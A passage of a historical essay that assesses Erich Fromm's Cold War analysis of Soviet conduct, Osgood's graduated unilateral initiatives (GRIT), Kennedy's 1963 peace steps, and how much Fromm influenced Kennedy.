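The book also describes a managerial state, and says more about why Soviet leaders still talked like revolutionaries. Fromm distinguished an ideal, which people try to live by, from an ideology, which is an ideal that rulers have turned into a ritual and use to keep people obedient. La Presse Anarchiste gives the example of Napoleon, who used the revolutionary ideals of liberty and equality to impose a dictatorship. In the same way, Fromm thought, Soviet officials recited Marx because the words held the country together and justified their own power. Marcus quotes his conclusion that a conservative power "has by its very nature no use for revolutionary movements abroad". Fromm's evidence was Stalin's conduct after 1945. Italy and France had large, armed and enthusiastic Communist parties, and Stalin had them cooperate with the other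 parties instead of calling for revolution.

Ward found much of this convincing and added an example that Fromm had missed. Finland had fought on Germany's side and shared a long border with the Soviet Union, but Moscow left it outside the Soviet bloc, which she thought a country bent on world conquest would hardly have done. She also found it plausible that Khrushchev was applying pressure over Berlin to secure his hold on Eastern Europe and keep nuclear weapons out of German hands. Chase had visited Russia in the summer of 1961 and found dread of Germany everywhere he went.

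Later historians have been less willing than Fromm was to treat Soviet ideology as ritual. Davy, in *Khrushchev Accidental Helper*, describes Khrushchev as a fervent believer in the ultimate victory of communism who saw everything in ideological terms but also wanted peace. Levine, in *Enemy*, argues more harshly that the fundamental attitudes of Khrushchev and most other Soviet leaders had not changed at all. If Davy is right, Fromm reached a sound conclusion through doubtful reasoning. Khrushchev could sincerely expect communism to win everywhere and still think nuclear war a stupid way to get there, since he could wait if he believed history was on his side.

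Pisko also reports two forecasts Fromm made about the Soviet system. He expected its police-state features to disappear as the country grew richer, and he thought capitalism would come to resemble the Soviet system unless the West returned to its humanist tradition. Soviet living standards did rise in the 1960s, and mass terror did not return, but the government still imprisoned dissidents and confined some of them in psychiatric hospitals. Real political freedom came in the late 1980s, when the economy was in trouble. As for the second forecast, the United States and the Soviet Union were still clearly different in 1985, though Fromm would have answered that he was writing about the longer run.

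### The missiles in Cuba

Near the end of the book, Fromm wrote that Khrushchev mainly wanted to end the Cold War with the United States and knew he could not if he built an anti-American political base in Cuba, let alone a military one. In October 1962, an American reconnaissance aircraft photographed Soviet missile sites on the island. Time recalled Fromm's claim in a hostile review of another of his books and suggested that he "should never have deserted Freud—or the couch".

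Fromm admitted the error in his second preface, written early in 1963. He remarked that many departments of the American government had apparently made the same mistake, and he was right. On 19 September 1962 the American intelligence agencies had formally judged it unlikely that Moscow would put missiles in Cuba, since doing so would depart from its usual caution. They had followed Fromm's rule of asking what a careful opponent would probably do. John McCone, the director of the CIA, suspected missiles anyway, and reconnaissance flights confirmed that they were there. Fromm's rule therefore needs an exception, because checking for an improbable danger is not paranoid when the check is easy.

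Fromm thought the rest of his reading of Khrushchev still held. Khrushchev had removed the missiles from Cuba. He had stopped insisting on a separate peace treaty with East Germany, which he had been announcing as imminent for over four years, and he had accepted in principle that foreign inspectors could enter the Soviet Union to check a test ban. Fromm took these steps as proof that Khrushchev still wanted an understanding with Washington. But Khrushchev might have taken the same steps out of fear, and an American hawk could cite each one as a success for deterrence. The test ban treaty of August 1963, which came after Fromm had written the preface, is somewhat better evidence for his view, because nobody was threatening Khrushchev with war over it.

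Soviet records contradict two of the preface's claims about the crisis. Fromm wrote that Khrushchev "did not even try to keep the installation of the missiles a secret". But notes that Vladimir Malin, a senior party official, took at meetings of the Soviet leadership show that in May 1962 it planned to install the missiles secretly and announce them afterwards. The armed forces named the operation after a river in the Russian Arctic and issued winter clothing to mislead their own troops. On 18 October the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, assured Kennedy that Soviet help to Cuba was purely defensive. The crews did little to camouflage the sites during construction, which may have misled Fromm.

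He also dismissed Khrushchev's explanation, that the missiles were there to deter an American attack on Cuba, as the least plausible. He argued that because Kennedy had given a public warning in September, the missiles were more likely to provoke an attack than to prevent one. But the Soviet leaders had made their decision months before that warning, and little more than a year after the American-backed invasion at the Bay of Pigs. Malin's notes present the plan as a way of helping Cuba to hold out. Khrushchev also wanted to reduce the large American lead in long-range missiles, and most historians now give weight to both motives. Still, continuing after September was reckless, for the reason Fromm gave.

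Oddly, Fromm was quick to reject this explanation, though it suited his argument better than the others he listed, which included seeking strategic advantage and gaining leverage over Berlin. A leader taking a foolish risk to protect a small ally is much closer to Fromm's picture of Khrushchev than one trying to change the balance of power. The settlement was also consistent with a defensive motive. Kennedy publicly promised not to invade Cuba and privately agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey, though Fromm could not have known about the private agreement.

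Fromm stood by what he had said about Castro. He held that Castro had led his own social revolution and had turned to Moscow only when American hostility left him no other source of help. When Castro reportedly said that he had always been a Marxist-Leninist, Fromm dismissed this as bragging. He now conceded that Cuba had become a police state, but blamed this largely on American-supported attempts to overthrow its government.

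### China, Germany and the fall of Khrushchev

Fromm's best forecast was about China. In 1960 he wrote that Russia felt threatened by a potentially expansionist China and might one day see China the way Americans saw Russia. He devoted a chapter of *May Man Prevail?* to the conflict between the two Communist powers, which, he later recalled, many experts still played down at the time. By the end of 1962 Khrushchev was publicly comparing the Chinese to Trotsky, and in 1969 Soviet and Chinese soldiers fought on their border.

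Fromm also thought that China would probably prefer development to war if it received credits, free trade and its seat at the United Nations. Something like this happened later. China took the seat in 1971, hosted President Nixon in 1972 and opened its economy from 1978, although it also invaded Vietnam in 1979. Fromm hoped that Washington and Moscow together could keep China from getting the bomb, but they made no joint attempt before China tested one in October 1964.

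He was much less accurate about Germany. He thought the industrialists and generals who had backed the Kaiser and Hitler were in control again, and that a rearmed West Germany could turn against the West as easily as against the East. In January 1963 the chancellor, Konrad Adenauer, signed a treaty of friendship with the French president, Charles de Gaulle, and de Gaulle vetoed Britain's entry into the Common Market. Fromm believed an authoritarian Bonn–Paris axis was forming and might draw in Franco's Spain. He expected Germany to come to dominate it, and thought France and Germany would probably have nuclear weapons together.

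None of this happened. Fromm had wondered whether Adenauer disagreed with most of his own party about Britain, and thought the vote on ratifying the treaty would help to show whether he did. The West German parliament ratified the treaty that spring but added a preamble affirming the alliance with the United States and supporting British membership. Adenauer left office in October. West Germany signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969 and has remained a democracy without nuclear weapons of its own.

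The fear of a German bomb had some basis. In 1958 the French, Italian and West German defence ministers secretly agreed to develop nuclear weapons together, but de Gaulle cancelled the plan. Fromm's worst mistake about Germany was his claim, which Hausdorff reports, that only war could reunify the country. Germany reunited in 1990 by treaty, with Soviet consent. Fromm had reasoned from the character of the old German elite, much as the Americans he criticised reasoned from Lenin's writings, and had not allowed for how much West Germany had changed since 1945.

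In his last forecast, made in the second preface, Fromm warned that if the United States did not end the Cold War, hard-liners in China and Khrushchev's Stalinist opponents would force the Soviet Union into an aggressive policy, and its leaders might revive the dead revolutionary slogans to prepare their people for war. This makes his theory of ideology harder to test, because cautious Soviet behavior would fit his view that the slogans were a ritual, while aggressive behavior could be blamed on Washington for reviving them.

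Khrushchev's colleagues removed him in October 1964, while the Cold War continued. His successors, led by Leonid Brezhnev, stopped criticising Stalin, put writers on trial, sent an army into Czechoslovakia in 1968 and built enough missiles to match the Americans. But they did not make peace with China or prepare a revolutionary war, and in 1972 they signed an agreement with Nixon limiting strategic arms, so Fromm's warning was too pessimistic. His account of the Soviet system held up fairly well. He had said that its conservatism came from the interests of a ruling class, and it outlasted Khrushchev, in whom he had placed so much hope.

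### The Senate statement of 1974

When Fulbright's committee asked for his views, Fromm restated the thesis more confidently. He wrote that the Soviet Union was the most conservative power in Europe apart from Spain, and that it did not want a revolution anywhere in the world. A state in which party officials control the workers could not safely tolerate a genuine revolution elsewhere.

He supported this with a list of cases. Stalin had preferred Hitler to the risk of a German revolution, helped the Spanish Republic just enough to save face, ordered the French Communists to give up their arms after the liberation, abandoned the Greek Communists and opposed the Chinese revolution from the start. More recently, Moscow had done nothing for Salvador Allende, Chile's socialist president, whom the army overthrew in 1973. Fromm called Cuba the one apparent exception, but said the American boycott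 had made Castro so dependent on Soviet aid that Moscow could keep him from spreading revolution in Latin America.

The list is good evidence that Soviet leaders often sacrificed foreign Communists to their own interests. It is weaker evidence of a general rule, because Fromm left out Korea, where Stalin approved the North's invasion of the South in 1950, and Vietnam, where Soviet weapons were helping a Communist movement win as he wrote. A harder case for the rule came soon after, in 1975, when Castro sent troops to Angola, largely on his own initiative. With Soviet arms, they helped a Marxist movement take power in a country far beyond Moscow's military control. Fromm had written in 1960 that the Soviet Union might push into Africa, and events in Angola came close to that, but they did not fit what he told the Senate.

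The statement is also hard to reconcile with his trust in the sanity of leaders. Fromm wrote that if a crisis in a region such as the Middle East got out of hand, the governing establishments of both powers would choose certain destruction over humiliation or defeat. A few pages later he described the Soviet leaders as no more suicidal than the Americans. In 1962 Khrushchev had accepted a public humiliation to avoid a war, as Fromm would earlier have predicted.

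Fromm died in March 1980, three months after Soviet troops entered Afghanistan to save a Communist government from collapse. Nine years later, Gorbachev let the Communist governments of Eastern Europe fall without using Soviet troops to save them. That is hard to reconcile with a plan for world conquest, but Fromm's theory did not predict it either, since he expected a conservative Soviet ruling class to hold on to what it had.

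## The first steps Fromm proposed, and whether Washington listened

Even if Fromm was right that the Soviet leaders would respond to a friendly move, Washington still had to choose which move to make. Fromm wrote about three policies, which readers have often confused.

Fromm defended complete unilateral disarmament in "The Case for Unilateral Disarmament", his 1960 essay in *Daedalus*, but thought it impractical for the time being. He wanted governments to take graduated unilateral steps, which were limited, announced concessions that a country would make without a prior bargain, expecting its opponent to reciprocate. He hoped these steps would break the deadlock in negotiations and lead to universal disarmament under inspection, the goal of *May Man Prevail?*. He also wanted a status quo settlement, in which the United States and the Soviet Union would accept existing borders and spheres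 of influence and stop interfering in each other's spheres.

The essay's title therefore names a policy that Fromm did not expect anyone to adopt. Peace campaigners blurred the same distinction. The sociologist Irving Louis Horowitz, in *Unilateral Initiatives* (1965), complained that unilateralism had become a slogan and that many people cared more about being known as unilateralists than about disarmament. He thought this partly explained the movement's decline in Britain and the United States.

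### Osgood's six conditions

Fromm took his practical proposal from Charles Osgood, an American psychologist. In the negotiations of the 1950s, each side made its concessions depend on a matching, guaranteed concession from the other, and since neither trusted the other's guarantees, nothing happened. Osgood suggested that one side should simply go first. In an article of 1959, which Fromm quoted, he set six conditions for a step that would induce the opponent to follow:

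1. It puts the side that takes it at a clear military disadvantage, but not a crippling one.
2. The opponent can clearly see that it reduces the threat to him.
3. It does not increase the opponent's threat to the home territory of the side that takes it.
4. The opponent has an obvious way to reciprocate.
5. The side that takes it announces it in advance to allies, neutrals and the opponent, and explains its purpose, the policy it belongs to and the response it hopes for.
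6. It does not depend on a prior promise to reciprocate.

The first condition is meant to make the step believable, because a government planning to cheat could make a gesture that gave up nothing. But it conflicts with the third. Fromm saw this and wrote in a note that the third could only be an ideal, since anything that weakens one side's power to attack benefits the other to some extent.

Recent American policy offered some evidence for the last two conditions. Senator Hubert Humphrey, who chaired the Senate's disarmament subcommittee, complained in the same issue of *Daedalus* that the State Department would propose mutual troop reductions to Moscow, and the Pentagon would then announce American cuts on its own. Washington lost something to bargain with and gained no goodwill, because nobody presented the cuts as evidence that it wanted peace. President Eisenhower's Open Skies proposal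 was well publicized but required Soviet agreement. In July 1955 he suggested that each country let the other photograph its territory from the air, and Moscow rejected the idea two weeks later, according to CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023).

Fromm gave examples of possible steps but left the details to specialists. The military steps included sharing scientific information, stopping nuclear tests, reducing troops, evacuating one or more bases and ending German rearmament. He also proposed political steps, such as admitting Communist China to the United Nations and recognising the Oder-Neisse line, the border between Germany and Poland since 1945. In return he expected Moscow to curb Chinese aggression and stay out of the Middle and Far East.

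Stopping atmospheric tests fits Osgood's conditions best, because the other side can detect large explosions from abroad and can respond by stopping its own tests. Ending German rearmament fits them less well, because an ally would have borne much of the burden. The bargain over China looks doubtful even on Fromm's own account. He thought Russia felt threatened by China, so it is hard to see how Moscow could have restrained Peking in exchange for an American favour.

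### How much a step would risk

Fromm admitted that graduated steps carried risks and "must do so by the very nature of the idea". He defended them by arguing that negotiation had failed and would probably keep failing, that the arms race would end in destruction or the slow loss of the values it was meant to protect, and that no single step could cripple the country that took it.

This argument requires much less confidence in Soviet intentions than complete disarmament does. If a country loses one unit of security when its step goes unanswered and gains three when it is answered, the step is worth taking whenever the chance of an answer is above one in four. The numbers are invented, but they show why Fromm could be badly wrong about Khrushchev and still have a reasonable policy. If he were wrong, the United States would lose a base or a series of tests and learn something from the result,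 whereas the same mistake after complete disarmament could lose the country its independence.

But small losses add up, and the essay gives no rule for when to stop. The statement that Fromm took to Moscow in 1962 even recommended continuing without an immediate response. Osgood dealt with this problem that year in his book *An Alternative to War or Surrender*, where he called his method GRIT, for graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension reduction. Under his rules, reprinted in Clinton St. Quarterly (1987), a country should keep taking initiatives for a considerable time whatever the opponent does, but increase the risk only as the opponent reciprocates. It should also vary the initiatives, so that a cultural or economic gesture might follow a military one.

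Sarah Bidgood's *Just GRIT and Bear It* (2021) recommends GRIT for relations with Russia but notes an objection by the political scientist Nicholas Wheeler. An opponent who behaves well over small matters may be tempted to cheat once the stakes are high, and nothing in GRIT prevents that. By 1980 Osgood had expanded his list to ten conditions, and Bidgood observes that the new ones did much more to protect a country whose opponent acted in bad faith.

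### The Committees of Correspondence make the same retreat

The Committees of Correspondence, the peace group that Fromm helped to sponsor, also moved in 1960 from calling for disarmament to proposing steps toward it. The group first met in March at Bear Mountain, New York. Its working paper that spring proposed that the United States destroy its thermonuclear weapons as an independent initiative. The drafters accepted that the result might be "invasion, conquest and tyranny" but thought that societies had recovered from comparable disasters, whereas nobody could count on recovering from a nuclear war.

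The group left these passages out of its final statement, issued on 1 August, as The Harvard Crimson showed by printing the two versions together. The statement called instead for "unilateral steps toward disarmament". The group argued that the United States should not resume nuclear testing or start a civil defence programme, because doing so would provoke the other side and make war seem more tolerable. The country could turn its chemical and biological weapons laboratories to constructive work. In the Geneva test ban talks, it should accept that a few small explosions might go undetected in exchange for an international arms control authority.

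The group still rejected deterrence outright and changed only what it asked Washington to do first. Fromm made the same adjustment in his essay a few months later, though he still argued for complete disarmament alongside the practical proposal.

### Objections, and Fromm's replies

Jerome Wiesner wrote in his foreword to the Daedalus issue that the Western allies could probably not end the arms race safely by unilateral action, and he doubted that Soviet leaders would think it safe for them either. He wanted the nations to work together towards agreements. His objection is strong against complete unilateral disarmament but weaker against graduated steps, which Fromm meant to get negotiations moving. The two men disagreed mainly about whether talks could succeed without such steps.

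Donald Brennan doubted that a disarmed country could survive politically, and added that another nation might make large demands on its economic output. Fromm rejected the assumption that disarmament meant giving in. He called disarmament an act of "courage and resistance", possible only after a deep moral change in the people who undertook it.

Some supporters of disarmament, among them the British writer Stephen King-Hall, advocated nonviolent resistance and pointed to India under British rule and Norway under the Nazis as examples. Others imagined citizens fighting an invader with rifles, pistols or knives. Fromm thought either kind of resistance might deter an aggressor, and he considered this idea at least more realistic than expecting a nuclear war to end in victory for democracy.

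His examples are less encouraging than he suggests. Norwegian teachers defeated an attempt to Nazify the schools in 1942, but the occupation lasted until Germany lost the war. In 1956, four years before he wrote, Hungarians fought Soviet tanks with rifles and petrol bombs, and the Soviet army crushed them in about a week. Occupying a country the size of the United States would have been far harder, so Hungary doesn't refute him, but he should have discussed it. If disarmament requires a moral transformation first, a government cannot simply adopt it as a policy, which is a better reason for calling it impractical than the one he gives.

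Critics also called his position "soft" on Communism. Fromm replied that the worst feature of the Soviet system was an all-powerful state, and that an arms race strengthens the state everywhere. He concluded that those who wanted to disarm were the most radical opponents of the Soviet principle. His reply answers the charge that he sympathised with Moscow, but not the charge that his policy would have helped Moscow, whatever his motives.

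These disputes rested on the question of what caused the danger. Fromm quoted Herman Kahn, who did not favor disarmament but saw, apart from ideology and the problem of security itself, no objective quarrel between the two countries that justified the risks they were running. Fromm reasoned that if fear was the main cause of war, disarming one side would remove that cause.

Horowitz thought this ignored how people behave under stress. Years of the Cold War had hardened irrational attitudes into national positions, and unilateral steps might frighten people further, especially workers whose jobs depended on making weapons. He suggested that the two powers might have to reach agreements first, which would make unilateral steps possible later, the reverse of Fromm's order. He also pointed out that a settlement based on spheres of interest would be hard to accept for newly independent countries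 and for the Poles and Hungarians, whom the status quo would leave under Soviet control.

### Kennedy's experiment of 1963

The best early test of graduated steps came in the summer of 1963. In a speech at American University in Washington on 10 June, President Kennedy asked Americans to re-examine their attitudes to peace and the Soviet Union. He announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states did not. Five days later Khrushchev said he was halting production of strategic bombers, and on 20 June the two governments agreed to set up the hotline. In July they agreed with Britain on a test ban. The treaty, which prohibited tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, took effect on 10 October. Waging Nonviolence (2013) describes it as a result of Kennedy's steps.

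The sociologist Amitai Etzioni (1970), in *The Kennedy Experiment*, first published in 1967, treated these months as a test of Osgood's approach. In passages that Clinton St. Quarterly quotes, he describes how Moscow went beyond matching American moves and began to make its own. Washington then had to respond or weaken the new spirit, and it risked losing control of the process. By autumn the exchanges were slowing, on Etzioni's reading because the method had worked better than Washington wanted. West Germany objected to the exchanges, an election year was approaching, and the administration worried that Western hopes were running too high.

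Matthew Bunn is still more favourable in the Belfer Center's *Bold Initiatives to Reduce Tensions* (2013). He says Etzioni missed initiatives that continued under President Johnson, and lists reciprocal cuts in the production of nuclear material for weapons, in defence budgets and in front-line troops in Central Europe.

There are good reasons to be more cautious. Neither country had tested in the atmosphere since 1962, so Kennedy gave up little, and by Osgood's first condition the suspension was a weak step. In the same speech, he announced that Khrushchev had agreed to high-level test ban talks in Moscow, so the Soviet Union had decided to negotiate before it heard the American offer. An essay on the test ban in The New York Review of Books attributes the treaty to the shock of the Cuban missile crisis and to Khrushchev's desperate need to reduce the cost of the arms race. In *A UK–Russian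 Conversation on Arms Control, Strategic Stability and Ukraine*, a discussion with Andrei Kortunov, the British defence analyst Malcolm Chalmers says that binding treaties have come only after tension had fallen, though he thinks Osgood's method is a way to lower it.

According to Clinton St. Quarterly, McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, later said that Kennedy had planned no initiatives beyond the speech and that Bundy had only recently heard of GRIT. The episode still counts as evidence, because a policy can follow Osgood's pattern by accident, but Bundy's account means that nobody carried out the sustained programme Osgood recommended. The speech probably helped speed up a thaw that had already begun. The treaty left underground testing legal, and the two countries conducted more nuclear tests after it than before.

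An earlier exchange, the testing moratorium that followed the Soviet announcement of 1958, ended when the Soviet Union resumed testing in 1961. The moratorium began after what CNA describes as many hurried tests, and it had no inspection system, so the Soviet Union could prepare its new test series in secret. Steps like this need no treaty, which makes them easy to take but also easy to reverse.

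Unilateral steps had their largest success in 1991. On 27 September President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons from abroad, remove tactical nuclear weapons from surface ships and take its bombers off alert. He asked Moscow to do the same, and Gorbachev announced similar measures eight days later. Bidgood counts this as a second use of GRIT. The cuts covered thousands of weapons and took far less time than a treaty would have, but neither side could inspect the other's compliance. The Cold War was nearly over by then, so the exchange is weak evidence that such steps can begin to improve relations between governments that still regard each other as enemies.

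### Whether Fromm influenced Kennedy

Lawrence Friedman, in his biography *The Lives of Erich Fromm* (2013), makes a large claim for Fromm's influence. He writes that Kennedy noticed the *Daedalus* essay, told his advisers to consider its proposal, and echoed its reasoning and some of its language in the American University speech. He also says Fromm called for a strong federal disarmament agency, and connects this with the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, which Congress created in September 1961 at Kennedy's request.

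The printed essay contains no such call. Humphrey's article in the same issue does, as its subject is how the government should organise itself for arms control. Humphrey proposed a National Peace Agency with its own budget for research, planning and coordinating policy. He had introduced a bill on 4 February 1960 to create one, months before the issue appeared. Kennedy, then a senator, had proposed an arms control research institute that March. Friedman may have confused Fromm's essay with Humphrey's article. He also describes Fromm's plan as a stream of proposals to the Soviets, although its main point was to act without waiting for agreement.

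The firmest part of Friedman's case is his report that Bundy put several of Fromm's writings on Soviet and German politics into Kennedy's briefing materials. David Riesman and Michael Maccoby, two of Fromm's friends, had been determined to get his ideas to Bundy during the Berlin and Cuban crises, especially information on Germany that the State Department did not have. So Fromm's work did reach the White House, but the papers Friedman describes were not about graduated steps, and Fromm's forecasts were worst on Germany. Friedman admits that there is no way to tell how seriously Kennedy took Fromm.

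The rest is inference. Friedman writes that there is "reason to believe" Kennedy telephoned Fromm soon after the missile crisis, which is much weaker evidence than a record of a call. The likeness between the speech and the essay proves little, because many people in the peace movement were making the same arguments. One of them was Norman Cousins, who had much more direct access to the president. Cousins met Khrushchev in April 1963, urged Kennedy afterwards to make a dramatic new approach to Moscow, and sent suggestions to Theodore Sorensen, who drafted the speech. If an idea from SANE's circle reached Kennedy that spring, it more likely came through Cousins than through Fromm.

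Osgood's influence is nearly as uncertain. Bunn says Kennedy knew Osgood's book. Bidgood found two copies listed in a guide to Kennedy's papers, but a member of the public in Michigan had sent one of them, and a listing does not show that Kennedy read either.

Reviewers of Friedman's biography were cautious about Fromm's influence. The New York Review of Books allowed that Fromm "may even have had some influence" on Kennedy through politicians and academics he knew. In *Rediscovering Erich Fromm*, the historian Robert Genter (2014) thought that Friedman strained to rank Fromm with other public intellectuals and that Arthur Schlesinger had far more effect on government policy. In *Recovering Erich Fromm's Life* (2006), a lecture from his years researching the biography, Friedman had named Senator Fulbright and Adlai Stevenson among the people Fromm strongly influenced, without mentioning Kennedy.

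Fromm's associates wrote as though the administration had not taken their advice. In *Berlin* (1961), a July newsletter with Fromm's name on its letterhead, the Committee of Correspondence lamented that after a hopeful start to the year "the old pattern has reasserted itself". Maccoby (1971), who had tried to bring Fromm's ideas to Bundy, tentatively concluded that the character of Kennedy and his chief advisers had helped set American policy on a course of war. He thought they shared a compulsive need to win.
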